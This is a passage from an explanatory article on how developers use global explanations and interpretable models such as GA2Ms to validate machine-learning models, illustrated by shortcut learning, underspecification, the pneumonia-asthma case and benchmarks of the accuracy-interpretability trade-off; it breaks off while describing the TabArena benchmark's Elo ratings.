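# Global Model-Specific Explanations for Developers: Accuracy, Interpretability and Validation Before Deployment

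## What developers need to know about a model before deployment

A global model-specific explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves over all its inputs, and is computed from the model's own internal structure. It is mainly for the developers who built the model. Before release, they must validate the model, which means checking whether it is fit for its intended use. They usually do this by scoring it on held-out data. Explanations have a place in validation because that score measures how often the model is right, but not which patterns in the data make it right.

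### Training and the held-out test

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a scan or a patient record, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a risk. Programmers don't write the model's rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn." They choose a general form for the model, with anything from a handful to billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure alters those numbers until the outputs fit examples with known answers.

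A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise the examples it was trained on, so success on them is weak evidence that it will succeed on new ones. Developers therefore hold back part of the data, called the held-out test set, and score the finished model on it. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy is misleading when one answer is rare. If one patient in a hundred dies, a program that outputs "survives" for everybody is 99% accurate but identifies none of the patients who die. The AUC ("area under the curve") avoids this problem. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The program that gives every patient the same answer has an AUC of 0.5.

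The test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a good result on either score supports claims only about new data from that source.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 test scans, half of them from patients with a disease. One of its scanners leaves a small mark in the corner of the image. Because the hospital sends most of its sickest patients to that scanner, the presence or absence of the mark matches the diagnosis in 950 scans. The developers have two candidate models. Model A responds to signs of disease in the tissue and is right for 900 scans (90%), while model B responds to the mark and is right for 950 (95%). Model B also has the higher AUC, 0.95 compared with 0.90, if each model outputs only yes or no and makes as many errors on ill patients as on healthy ones, so developers who choose by either score will release model B.

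At the next hospital, half the patients are again ill, but the marks appear at random. Half of the marked patients are ill and half of the unmarked ones are well, so model B is right 50% of the time. Model A is still right 90% of the time, provided the disease looks the same there. Over 1,000 new patients, model B makes 400 more wrong diagnoses than model A.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The surgeons may have known things that the photographs do not show, in which case a model has to use the ink to score as well as possible on the collected photographs. But the ink would be absent in practice, where the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis.

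Developers can also overlook a shortcut that is not visible at all. Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, examined a widely used data set for recognising which application produced a stretch of encrypted network traffic. They reduced each connection to its two port numbers and its protocol, which are addressing details rather than content, and found that on average 87% of these combinations occurred with only one application. A classifier could score very well by learning the combinations. Many studies also split this kind of data packet by packet, so packets from one connection land in both the training and test sets, which inflates the score further. The 87% figure shows that the shortcut was available, but developers need some way of examining a particular classifier to find out whether it used the shortcut.

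### Equal scores, different models

In the scanner example, the wrong pattern scores best on the held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and argue that it accounts for only part of the trouble. The other part appears when models tie. If the mark agreed with the diagnosis in 900 cases instead of 950, models A and B would have the same score, and the developers would have no reason to prefer either. Which one they end up with may then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting values before training.

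This is underspecification. Write $f$ for a model, $P$ for the distribution from which the training and test data both come, and $\ell$ for a penalty on wrong answers. Training searches for a model with a low expected penalty,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

and the held-out test estimates the same quantity. A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many models whose $R_P$ is about equally low. On data from $P$ these models are interchangeable. On data from anywhere else they may not be. D'Amour and colleagues compare the situation to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations: $x + y = 10$ has the solution (5, 5) and also the solution (1, 9), and nothing in the equation favours one of them. They credit earlier research with the observation that one learning problem can have many near-equal solutions. What they add is the argument that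 this is a key reason why models fail after release.

Their evidence comes from production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained models repeatedly with changes that do not affect the held-out score, such as a new random seed, and then ran stress tests, which probe a model's behaviour on inputs chosen for the purpose. They found signs of underspecification in every application. The important sign was that models with matching test scores behaved differently from one another in the stress tests, whereas a structural fault should show up in all of them alike.

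Stress tests come in several forms, and the original scanner example, with its 95% agreement, shows what each can do:

- A stratified test scores the model separately on subgroups. On the 50 scans where mark and diagnosis disagree, model B is wrong every time. Model A is right on about 45, if its errors have nothing to do with the mark.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as scans from another hospital.
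- A contrastive test alters one input and compares the outputs. If the developers erase the mark from a scan and the diagnosis changes, the model was using the mark.

The stratified and contrastive tests work only if the developer already suspects the mark. The shifted test works without that suspicion, and it can expose a serious drop in performance, as it did when researchers tried detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays on images from other hospitals. But it does not identify the cause, and it would miss the problem if the second hospital also sent its sickest patients to one marked scanner, because model B would again score very well. Developers therefore need a way to find out which patterns a model relies on without having to suspect them first.

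### Kinds of explanation

*A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023), a review of more than 50 surveys, defines a global explanation as one that explains the model and its logic as a whole. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why a model classified one example as a car. For model B, a local explanation would be that it labelled this scan "ill" because of the mark in the corner. The global explanation is that B's output depends on the mark and not on the tissue. Developers can sometimes build a global explanation from local ones, for instance by explaining several hundred scans and noticing that the same corner appears in many of the explanations.

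Methods also differ in what they need from the model. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. One common method shuffles a single feature among the test cases and measures how much accuracy falls. If the developers shuffle the marks among the 1,000 scans, model B's accuracy drops from 95% to about 50% and model A's does not change. A model-specific method uses the internal structure of one class of models. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, this can be as simple as reading the weights. In a network for images, it may mean searching for the pictures that most strongly activate a given internal unit. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, credit model-specific methods with the detail they can draw on and model-agnostic ones with versatility, since they work on any model without access to its internals.

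Some models, called interpretable models, need no separate explanation because a person can read their parts directly. The textbook chapter *Explainability* takes its main example from American courts, where commercial tools predict whether a person will reoffend. Researchers trained a scorecard on the same data, with similar accuracy. It adds up points for five factors drawn from three facts: age at release, number of prior arrests, and whether any of those arrests was for a misdemeanour. A judge can work out the score by hand. Even so, a person can read such a model completely and not know whether it is right. The scorecard's age cut-offs are 24 and 40, for example, but the reason for those ages lies in the data and the learning algorithm.

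When nobody can read a model directly, developers compute a post hoc explanation after training. Some authors reserve "post hoc" for explanations based only on external observation of the model. Because a post hoc explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. The usual example is a surrogate, a simple model that developers train to imitate a complicated model's outputs and then read in its place. *Explainability* warns that a surrogate for a reoffending tool might use a person's sex when the tool does not, even if the surrogate fits the tool closely.

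In the scanner example, a surrogate could depend on the tissue alone, as model A does. If its errors are unrelated to the mark, it will match model B's output on 860 of the 1,000 test scans (both are right on 855 and both are wrong on 5). A developer who read this surrogate would wrongly conclude that model B recognises the disease.

### What developers ask and what users ask

Different people need different explanations of a model. A defendant wants to know about their own risk score. If the tool used the wrong age, they have grounds for an appeal, however the tool behaves for everybody else. Developers have to decide whether to release, repair or withhold the whole model. A sensible-looking explanation of one medical scan does little to settle that, since a model may rely on the right signs in one case and the wrong ones in the next hundred. Developers do use local explanations, mostly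 to investigate individual failures, but they need global explanations to decide whether to deploy the model.

Developers also have better access to the model than outside auditors do. Auditors of a proprietary tool can often see only its inputs and outputs, which is why many of them use surrogates. Developers have the trained model itself and can use methods that depend on its structure. They still need a way to interpret it, because a list of a million weights explains nothing on its own. Debugging by developers is by far the most common use of explanation tools, according to a 2020 study that *Explainability* cites.

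The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws "a clear distinction" between two kinds of explainability in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). Development explainability (in full, "development & post-ops") is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who need to understand the model. Operational explainability is for flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who need usable, timely information on how the system came to a result. Development explanations should at least help to strengthen the link between input and output, detect bias that remains in the trained model, and support the absence of unintended behaviour. EASA directs explanations of the whole model to the people involved in development and investigation, while explanations of single outputs may be useful to everyone.

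EASA pairs "global" with "a priori" and "local" with "post hoc", but in wider usage a global explanation that developers compute after training is also post hoc.

Issue 02 is non-binding guidance, and its successor, Proposed Issue 03, is still a draft. EASA (2026) invited comments on the draft until 12 August, and EASA (2026) still listed it as a proposal in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The draft extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post on the draft's opening chapters, says it keeps the split between operational and development explainability. The detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation that EASA proposed in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, are moving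 towards regulation separately.

EASA's aims for development explainability rest on the assumption that explanations can give developers what they need. Whether they can is an empirical matter that depends on the answers to three questions.

Mumuni and Mumuni present the usual view that more accurate models tend to be less interpretable, but they add that simple models compete well on simpler problems. The courtroom scorecard is one example of a readable model with little loss of accuracy. If such cases are common, many developers could avoid post hoc explanation.

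A readable pneumonia model revealed a wrong pattern it had learned, in which having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. It is much less clear whether a post hoc explanation of an opaque model will expose a fault that its developers do not already suspect.

And when developers do find a wrong pattern and act on it, does the model get better?

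## Pneumonia risk: an accurate neural network that was withheld

Researchers in the United States found the asthma pattern in the mid-1990s while comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. A neural network was the most accurate, but the researchers thought it too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each feature one weight. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that decision and describes what a readable but more flexible model learned from the same records two decades later.

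### What the network offered, and why it stayed out of use

The researchers gave up different amounts of accuracy on their two data sets. The larger one held the records of 14,199 hospital patients, with 46 features for each. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on it and counted how many of the patients each model predicted would survive had died. The eight error rates differed by no more than one percentage point. According to Caruana and colleagues, the network's AUC on these records was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression.

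The gap was much wider on the smaller data set, which covered 2,287 patients, including some whom doctors had treated at home. Here the models had to predict any "dire outcome", meaning death, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports an AUC of 0.863 for the best network and 0.774 for logistic regression. More than half of that gap may come from one poorly fitted regression. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 with 800 training cases, and it got worse when the researchers doubled the data, possibly because of the way they selected its variables. The best network was an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each, which people could not read. Even on this data set, a readable set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly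 different from the network's score.

The warning about the network came from a rule learner of this kind, which produced the rule on one of the data sets that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls taking the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them quickly, sometimes straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

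None of the 46 features in the larger data set records treatment, so a model trained on it cannot separate the effect of asthma from that of the care asthmatics receive. Testing on held-out patients does not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics among them received the same care. A model that rates asthmatics as low-risk is correct about patients whom doctors treat aggressively, but it is dangerous if doctors use it to decide whom to send home.

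Cooper and colleagues had data only on inpatients for their 1997 study, so they explicitly assumed that anyone with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption fails here, and they could not test it by sending patients home at random, since some would have needed a hospital.

Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair the asthma error, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they withheld the network because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. The asthma pattern was visible in the rule learner's rules, but the more accurate network might have picked up other dangerous patterns that those rules had missed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive care, in which case a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma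 pattern too, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

This account is persuasive about the risk, but nobody showed that the network had learned the asthma pattern; the researchers inferred it from the rules. The story also comes from later recollection. The 1997 paper describes neural networks as hard to inspect and modify, but does not mention the asthma rule. The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, still makes a case for the network. If doctors had followed the network's predictions, they would have treated 394 of the 686 test patients at home instead of 280, and five patients in each group had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues made a preliminary estimate that this would save about $1.5 billion a year across the United States. The estimate assumes that the 132 of those 394 patients who had actually been in hospital would have done as well at home, and the asthma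 pattern calls that assumption into question.

### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with a generalized additive model, or GAM. If $p$ is the predicted probability of death, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of death, a scale on which 0 means a 50% risk and −2.2 means about 10%. The right-hand side starts from a baseline, $\beta_0$, and each curve $f_j$ adds or subtracts an amount that depends on the value of one feature, such as age. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

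Statisticians have used GAMs since the 1980s, originally with smooth curves called splines. The newer version builds its curves from shallow decision trees, by a procedure called boosting:

1. All the curves start flat. For each training patient, the program subtracts the current predicted probability from the outcome, which is 1 for death and 0 for survival. The difference is the residual, the part that the model has not yet explained.
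2. The program takes one feature and fits a small tree to the residuals, using splits on that feature alone. For age, the tree might separate patients under 50, from 50 to 70 and over 70, and give each group a correction.
3. It adds a fraction of the correction to the age curve, recalculates the residuals and moves on to another feature.

After many rounds, the small steps add up to a detailed curve. Every tree uses only one feature, so the program can add all the age trees into a single age curve without losing anything. The set of curves is therefore the model itself. Caruana and colleagues fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, a technique called bagging. They drew error bars around each curve from the spread among the 100 versions.

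A sum of separate curves cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. The GA2M adds terms for selected pairs:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)\in S} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Each $f_{ij}$ is a surface, which developers can view as a heat map. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, too many for anyone to read. The program therefore fits the single curves first, ranks the pairs by how well they explain the remaining error, and keeps the best few. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes one such method, FAST, as a greedy search that repeatedly adds whichever pair most reduces the remaining error. Cross-validation, which scores the model on parts of the training data it has not seen, determines how many pairs to keep. The pneumonia model kept ten, for a total of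 56 terms.

Caruana and colleagues compared the result with other methods on this data set and on a much larger one, used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The other methods included random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees into a model that people cannot read directly.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
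| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable models scored highest on the pneumonia data, but the margins are small. About 470 of the 4,352 test patients died, and with so few deaths an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.01 (the uncertainty in a comparison is somewhat smaller, because all the models were tested on the same patients). It is safer to conclude that the GA2M was no worse than the tree ensembles. The table doesn't include a neural network, though a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would give the old network an AUC near 0.86, about the same as the GA2M's. Benchmarks on many more data sets are needed to say how often additive models do this well.

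The GA2M's lead over logistic regression came mostly from how it handled continuous features. For the 1990s logistic regression, medical experts had divided these features into ranges, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of that lead.

### Reading the curves

Each graph plots a feature on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log-odds of death on the vertical axis. The program centres every term to average zero over the training patients. Positive values raise a patient's predicted risk and negative values lower it. An increase of 1 in the contribution multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

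The age curve is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66 and then faster, and crosses zero at about 70. It reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, where it levels off. It jumps slightly at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the jump at 67, since it can change people's activity and health insurance. They suggest that the jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but say it could also be an artefact. Above 100 the curve drops, which would mean that very old patients are at lower risk, but the data contain few people over 95 and the error bars there are wide.

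The model had learned the asthma pattern, and this time the developers could see it on a graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which looked suspicious because these patients, too, may seek care earlier and receive more of it. Caruana later added heart disease, and says that the rule learner had missed both the heart disease and the chest pain patterns. This supports the 1990s decision, since the data contained other dangerous-looking patterns that nobody on the project had recognised. But the explanation for them is still a conjecture. According to the 2015 paper, the chest pain and lung disease terms need investigation and would be removed or edited if the suspicion were confirmed.

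Other oddities came from how the hospitals had recorded the data. The heart-rate curve showed high risk at very low and very high rates, but hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The developers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database used zero for both normal and unmeasured values, and 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero. Blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, was coded the same way, and a zero lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If another hospital entered a real heart rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve where it had no training data.

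The strange curve led the developers to a problem they were not looking for, as a global explanation should. They could also have found it in the 1997 paper, which explains the zeros in a note to its list of variables. The same paper mentions a problem that no curve would show. The "admission" values were the most abnormal findings from the patient's first 48 hours in hospital, so some would not yet exist when a doctor was deciding whether to admit the patient.

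Reading every curve is practical with 56 terms but much harder with thousands. The readmission model, trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues explained its predictions for three patients rather than trying to go through the whole model, showing the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, four of the six were counts of earlier hospital stays.

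These explanations are local and partial. The patient's top six terms add up to about 1.5 on the log-odds scale. Moving from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 93% takes about 5, so more than two thirds of the increase came from other terms. Developers can sort the terms by importance and read the list from the top, as the paper recommends for large models. But a term that endangers a small group of patients may have little effect on overall accuracy, in which case it would be far down the list.

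### Editing a term

Because the model adds its terms together, developers can change one without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues say developers could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

Take an 86-year-old with asthma whose other features contribute nothing. In the data 10.86% of patients died, which corresponds to a baseline of about −2.1. The age curve adds 0.35. Suppose that the asthma term is −0.2. (The baseline and the asthma value are illustrative; only the age value comes from the published curve.) Then

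$$-2.1 + 0.35 - 0.2 = -1.95,$$

which is a risk of about 12%. If the developers redraw the asthma term as +0.2, the total becomes −1.55 and the risk is about 17%.

Doctors would probably admit this patient in either case. The 2005 study treated risks between 1% and 5% as the range that matters for choosing between home and hospital, although it predicted all dire outcomes, not only deaths. The edit matters more for a younger patient near the cut-off. If everything except asthma adds up to −3.4, the original term gives a risk of 2.7% and the edited one gives 3.9%. A hospital that admitted patients above 3% would send this patient home with the original model and admit them with the edited one.

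Developers can also constrain the shape of a curve. Caruana (2022) returned to the pneumonia data with an explainable boosting machine, the current name for boosted additive models of this kind. He removed the drop in predicted risk above age 100 by requiring that the age curve never fall.

Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, advises developers to keep suspect features such as asthma in the model rather than delete them from the data and train again. If asthma is missing during training, related features such as wheezing can absorb part of its effect, which spreads the pattern over several curves and makes it harder to see. Keeping the column until training is finished lets developers find the pattern in asthma's own curve and edit it there.

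Whether developers should edit the asthma term depends on what the model is for. An insurer setting premiums by forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the term, because it makes the forecast more accurate. The same term is harmful when a hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit. Caruana therefore argues that a learned pattern is not right or wrong in itself.

### When the same predictions allow different curves

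All of this assumes that the asthma curve shows the effect of asthma. It may not when features are correlated, because different sets of curves can then give the same predictions. For example, one of the 46 features in the pneumonia data is the number of diseases a patient has. The list of variables in the 1997 paper defines this as a count of ten conditions, including asthma, so the model receives asthma twice, as its own feature and as part of the count.

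Suppose again that the asthma term is −0.2, and that we add 0.3 to the risk for each of the ten diseases a patient has and subtract 0.3 times the number of diseases from the count curve. A patient with asthma and diabetes gains 0.6 from the two disease terms and loses 0.6 on the count curve. As long as the count is an exact total of the ten conditions, the changes cancel for every patient, so the new model gives the same predictions and has the same AUC. But its asthma term is now +0.1. A developer who would notice and correct the dangerous pattern in the first model might leave the second alone, because it shows asthma raising the risk, as doctors expect.

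Both sets of curves describe exactly what the model computes, so neither version is more faithful. The fitting procedure produces one rather than the other for reasons unrelated to medicine. The error bars give little protection against misreading the curves, because the same procedure produced all 100 resampled versions and may have divided the effect similarly each time. In this case, developers can avoid the mistake by reading the two terms together. Adding asthma to an otherwise healthy patient's record changes the asthma term and raises the count from 0 to 1, and the combined effect is the same in both models.

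Exact overlaps like this one are easy to find by checking the definitions. Approximate overlaps cause similar trouble, as Zhang and colleagues show with artificial data. The outcome in their data depended directly on three features, and one of those, $X_5$, was roughly the square of another feature, $X_3$. An additive model with the three correct features had an average error of 0.528 on test data. A model that used $X_3$ in place of $X_5$ had an error of 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. As with the underspecified pipelines that D'Amour and colleagues studied, the models are nearly equal in accuracy, but developers would draw different conclusions from them about what drives the outcome. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should show experts several models of similar accuracy instead of one.

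Pairs create a further ambiguity, because part of the effect of age can move from the age curve into a surface that includes age without changing any prediction. Caruana notes that the GA2M procedure is designed to keep as much of each effect as possible in the single curves, which makes them easier to interpret. Developers still have to read the curve and the surface together, because the age curve lowers the predicted risk for everyone under 50, while the surface for age and cancer adds the most risk for the youngest patients with cancer.

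### What the data cannot confirm

Even if the asthma term were unambiguous, developers could not tell from the data what to replace it with. Setting it to zero would treat asthma as irrelevant, but the doctors considered it a serious risk. A positive value would agree with the doctors, but the +0.2 in the example is a guess. The correct value depends on how many asthmatics would die if doctors sent them home, and the larger data set contains no patients who were sent home.

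The held-out test doesn't help here and may mislead. The test patients also received the usual care, so the original term predicts their deaths better than the edited one does. A developer who checks the repair by AUC will probably find that the score fell slightly.

Developers would need evidence about what happens when doctors use the model. Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial in which randomly chosen doctors would see the model's predictions and the others would not. The researchers would compare how many patients each group treated at home and how those patients fared. This design avoids sending patients home at random. Such trials are feasible, as the 2005 paper shows by citing a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. A trial of the edited pneumonia model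 would have to report results for asthmatics separately, because they are such a small group that harm to them could go unnoticed in the average.

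## Tabular data: how much accuracy interpretable models give up

On the pneumonia records, an interpretable model was at least as accurate as opaque tree ensembles. Those records are tabular, with one row per patient and one column per feature. Banks, shops and courts also keep many of their records in tables. If the pneumonia result is typical, developers who work with tabular data seldom need an opaque model. Yet many of them expect an interpretable model to be less accurate.

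This expected loss, usually called the accuracy-interpretability trade-off, can be a claim about the best model that could exist for a problem, the models a team can build with its own data and time, or what people understand when they use a model. These claims differ because a team may not find a readable model even if one exists, and a model that is readable in principle may still confuse its readers.

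### The argument and its premises

The case for a trade-off has three premises:

1. Accurate predictions need flexible functions, because outcomes rarely rise or fall in a straight line with each feature.
2. Flexible functions need interactions, because the effect of one feature often depends on another.
3. People cannot follow many interactions.

If all three hold, people cannot follow the most accurate models. Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, made a well-known version of this argument in 2001. He said that accuracy generally requires complex methods and that simple, interpretable functions are not the most accurate predictors.

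The third premise rests on how quickly the number of feature combinations grows. A model of the 46 pneumonia features needs at most 46 single-feature curves, but there are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs and 46 × 45 × 44 / 6 = 15,180 possible triples. At a minute each, a reader would need under an hour for the curves, about 17 hours for the pairs and more than six working weeks for the triples.

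The pneumonia results cast doubt on the second premise. The curves alone raised the AUC by 0.011 over logistic regression, and the ten pairs added only another 0.003. The third premise also matters less than it appears to from the arithmetic, because a model needs only the interactions that improve its predictions, and ten pairs were enough here.

This approach can fail when the outcome depends on three or more features together. Suppose that three features are each present in half of all patients, independently, and that patients fall ill when an odd number of the three is present. Knowing any two of the features leaves the chance of illness at 50%, so a program that adds pairs according to how much they reduce the error will find none worth adding. A decision tree with three levels of splits can represent the rule exactly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026)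 notes that GAMs perform worse on data dominated by such high-order interactions, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the data set is small.

For the best possible model, part of the conclusion is true by definition. Let $F$ be the set of all models, $S$ the readable ones among them, and $R_P(f)$ the expected penalty of model $f$ on new data, as before. Then

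$$\min_{f\in F} R_P(f) \le \min_{f\in S} R_P(f),$$

because every model in $S$ is also in $F$. The best readable model can tie with the best model of any kind but cannot beat it. The difference may still be zero, and the inequality does not apply to the models that training actually produces. With limited data, an unrestricted program may fit accidents of the sample, and a restricted one can then do better on new cases.

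### The Rashomon set

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her colleagues reply that the difference is often close to zero, because many tables allow a large number of different models with nearly the same score. Breiman had called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose expected penalty is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest:

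$$\{f\in F : R_P(f) \le \min_{g\in F} R_P(g) + \varepsilon\}.$$

If this set is large, they argue, it probably contains a simple model. Boosted additive models are an obvious candidate. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) describe them as very powerful and report that GAMs have done particularly well on large datasets of medical records with many continuous variables.

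Noise in the outcome is one reason to expect a large set. Suppose that a complex model is wrong in 5% of cases and a simple one in 10%, and that chance then reverses the outcome in 30% of cases, whatever the features are. A model with error rate $e$ now has the error rate

$$0.3(1-e) + 0.7e = 0.3 + 0.4e,$$

which is 32% for the complex model and 34% for the simple one. The gap has shrunk from five points to two. On a test set of 1,000 cases, each of those scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so developers might not notice the difference. Reoffending is noisy in this way, since two people with identical records may behave differently after release. That may be why the courtroom scorecard gave up so little accuracy.

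The argument is weaker when the features almost determine the outcome, because little noise is left to hide a simple model's mistakes. It can also fail even when the Rashomon set is large. The networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained from different random seeds had nearly equal scores, but all of them were opaque. The argument works only if simple models are spread widely enough among the complex ones that a good complex model usually has a simple one with similar predictions. In the example with an odd number of features, no additive model of curves and pairs comes close to the correct rule.

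Even when a good simple model exists, a team may not find it. Searching for the best small decision tree, for instance, can take far longer than growing an ordinary one. Even a small tolerance for extra error may matter in practice. If the error rate rises by two percentage points across 100,000 patients, the model makes 2,000 more wrong predictions.

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz draw on philosophy to argue that a genuine trade-off requires a hard choice, in which each option is better in some relevant respect. If an interpretable model predicts as well as an opaque one, developers who want both accuracy and interpretability don't face that choice.

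A large Rashomon set also raises Zhang and colleagues' concern that similarly accurate models can give different accounts of the data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares several algorithms for fitting GAMs and gives examples in which they led to different insights. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) proposes choosing among similarly accurate GAMs to suit the individual user. That may make a model easier to read, but a developer looking for dangerous patterns needs to know where the alternatives differ.

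### What counts as simple

To put a figure on the loss of accuracy, researchers need a measure of simplicity. The common measures count parts. For a linear model they count the weights that are not zero (fewer of them means a sparser model), and for a decision tree they count the splits. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, generalise these counts. They write $c(m)$ for the error of model $m$ and $L(m)$ for its complexity, and look for

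$$\min_m c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(m) \le \ell.$$

Solving this for every limit $\ell$ gives a Pareto front, a curve showing the lowest error available at each level of complexity. The accuracy given up for interpretability is the rise in error as the limit tightens.

One of their examples estimates a child's age from height and weight, both rescaled to a common range. The mean squared error is 2.04 with neither feature and 0.25 with both. The best model with height alone has an error of about 0.42, calculated from their figures, so a developer who drops weight keeps about 90% of the improvement from using both features.

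The same example shows that counting coefficients ignores the order in which people read them. In the two-feature model, weight has a coefficient of −0.94, although heavier children are generally older, because height already accounts for most of the effect. Someone who reads the height coefficient first has a rough model with an error of 1.13, while someone who starts with weight has an error of 4.74, which is worse than using no features. A sparsity measure gives both readings the same score for ease because they end with the same two coefficients. Counts are even less useful for comparing different kinds of model, because nobody can say how many splits are as hard to read as one curve.

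### Additive models against black boxes

Benchmarks compare the models that a fixed amount of data and tuning produces. They cannot show what the best possible model would be, but they are closer to a team's situation. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early comparison by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of potentially much more complex ones. But the remaining difference can matter, and both kinds of model have improved since.

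Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven newer kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They searched extensively for good settings for each model and scored the results by cross-validation, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is good evidence against the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but it doesn't mean that additive models do as well on every data set, or even on average.

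*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that compares interpretable methods but does not measure how much accuracy these methods give up. It tested 12 methods on 216 real data sets, with more than 700,000 training runs. Nine of the methods predict quantities and seven predict classes, with four in both groups. On the 137 data sets with a quantity to predict, the two best methods were explainable boosting machines (EBMs, the boosted additive models of the previous section) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. On the 79 classification sets, there was no stable ranking. Methods that explicitly search for a sparse model took significantly longer to train.

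The study can help a team choose which interpretable models to try, but none of its 16 methods is a black box, so it cannot show how much accuracy the team would give up by ruling black boxes out. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) compares EBMs with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. On regression data from the same repository, EBMs had a better average rank than XGBoost, though the paper still describes a gap between interpretable models and black boxes.

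The most careful general benchmark gives a less favourable result. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51, after removing duplicates, artificial problems, data with leaks and sets too small or too large for their purpose. They tried up to 200 random settings for most models in addition to the default, with up to an hour for each setting on each training split. They then rated the models with Elo, the system used for chess players. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of contests that A wins is

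$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

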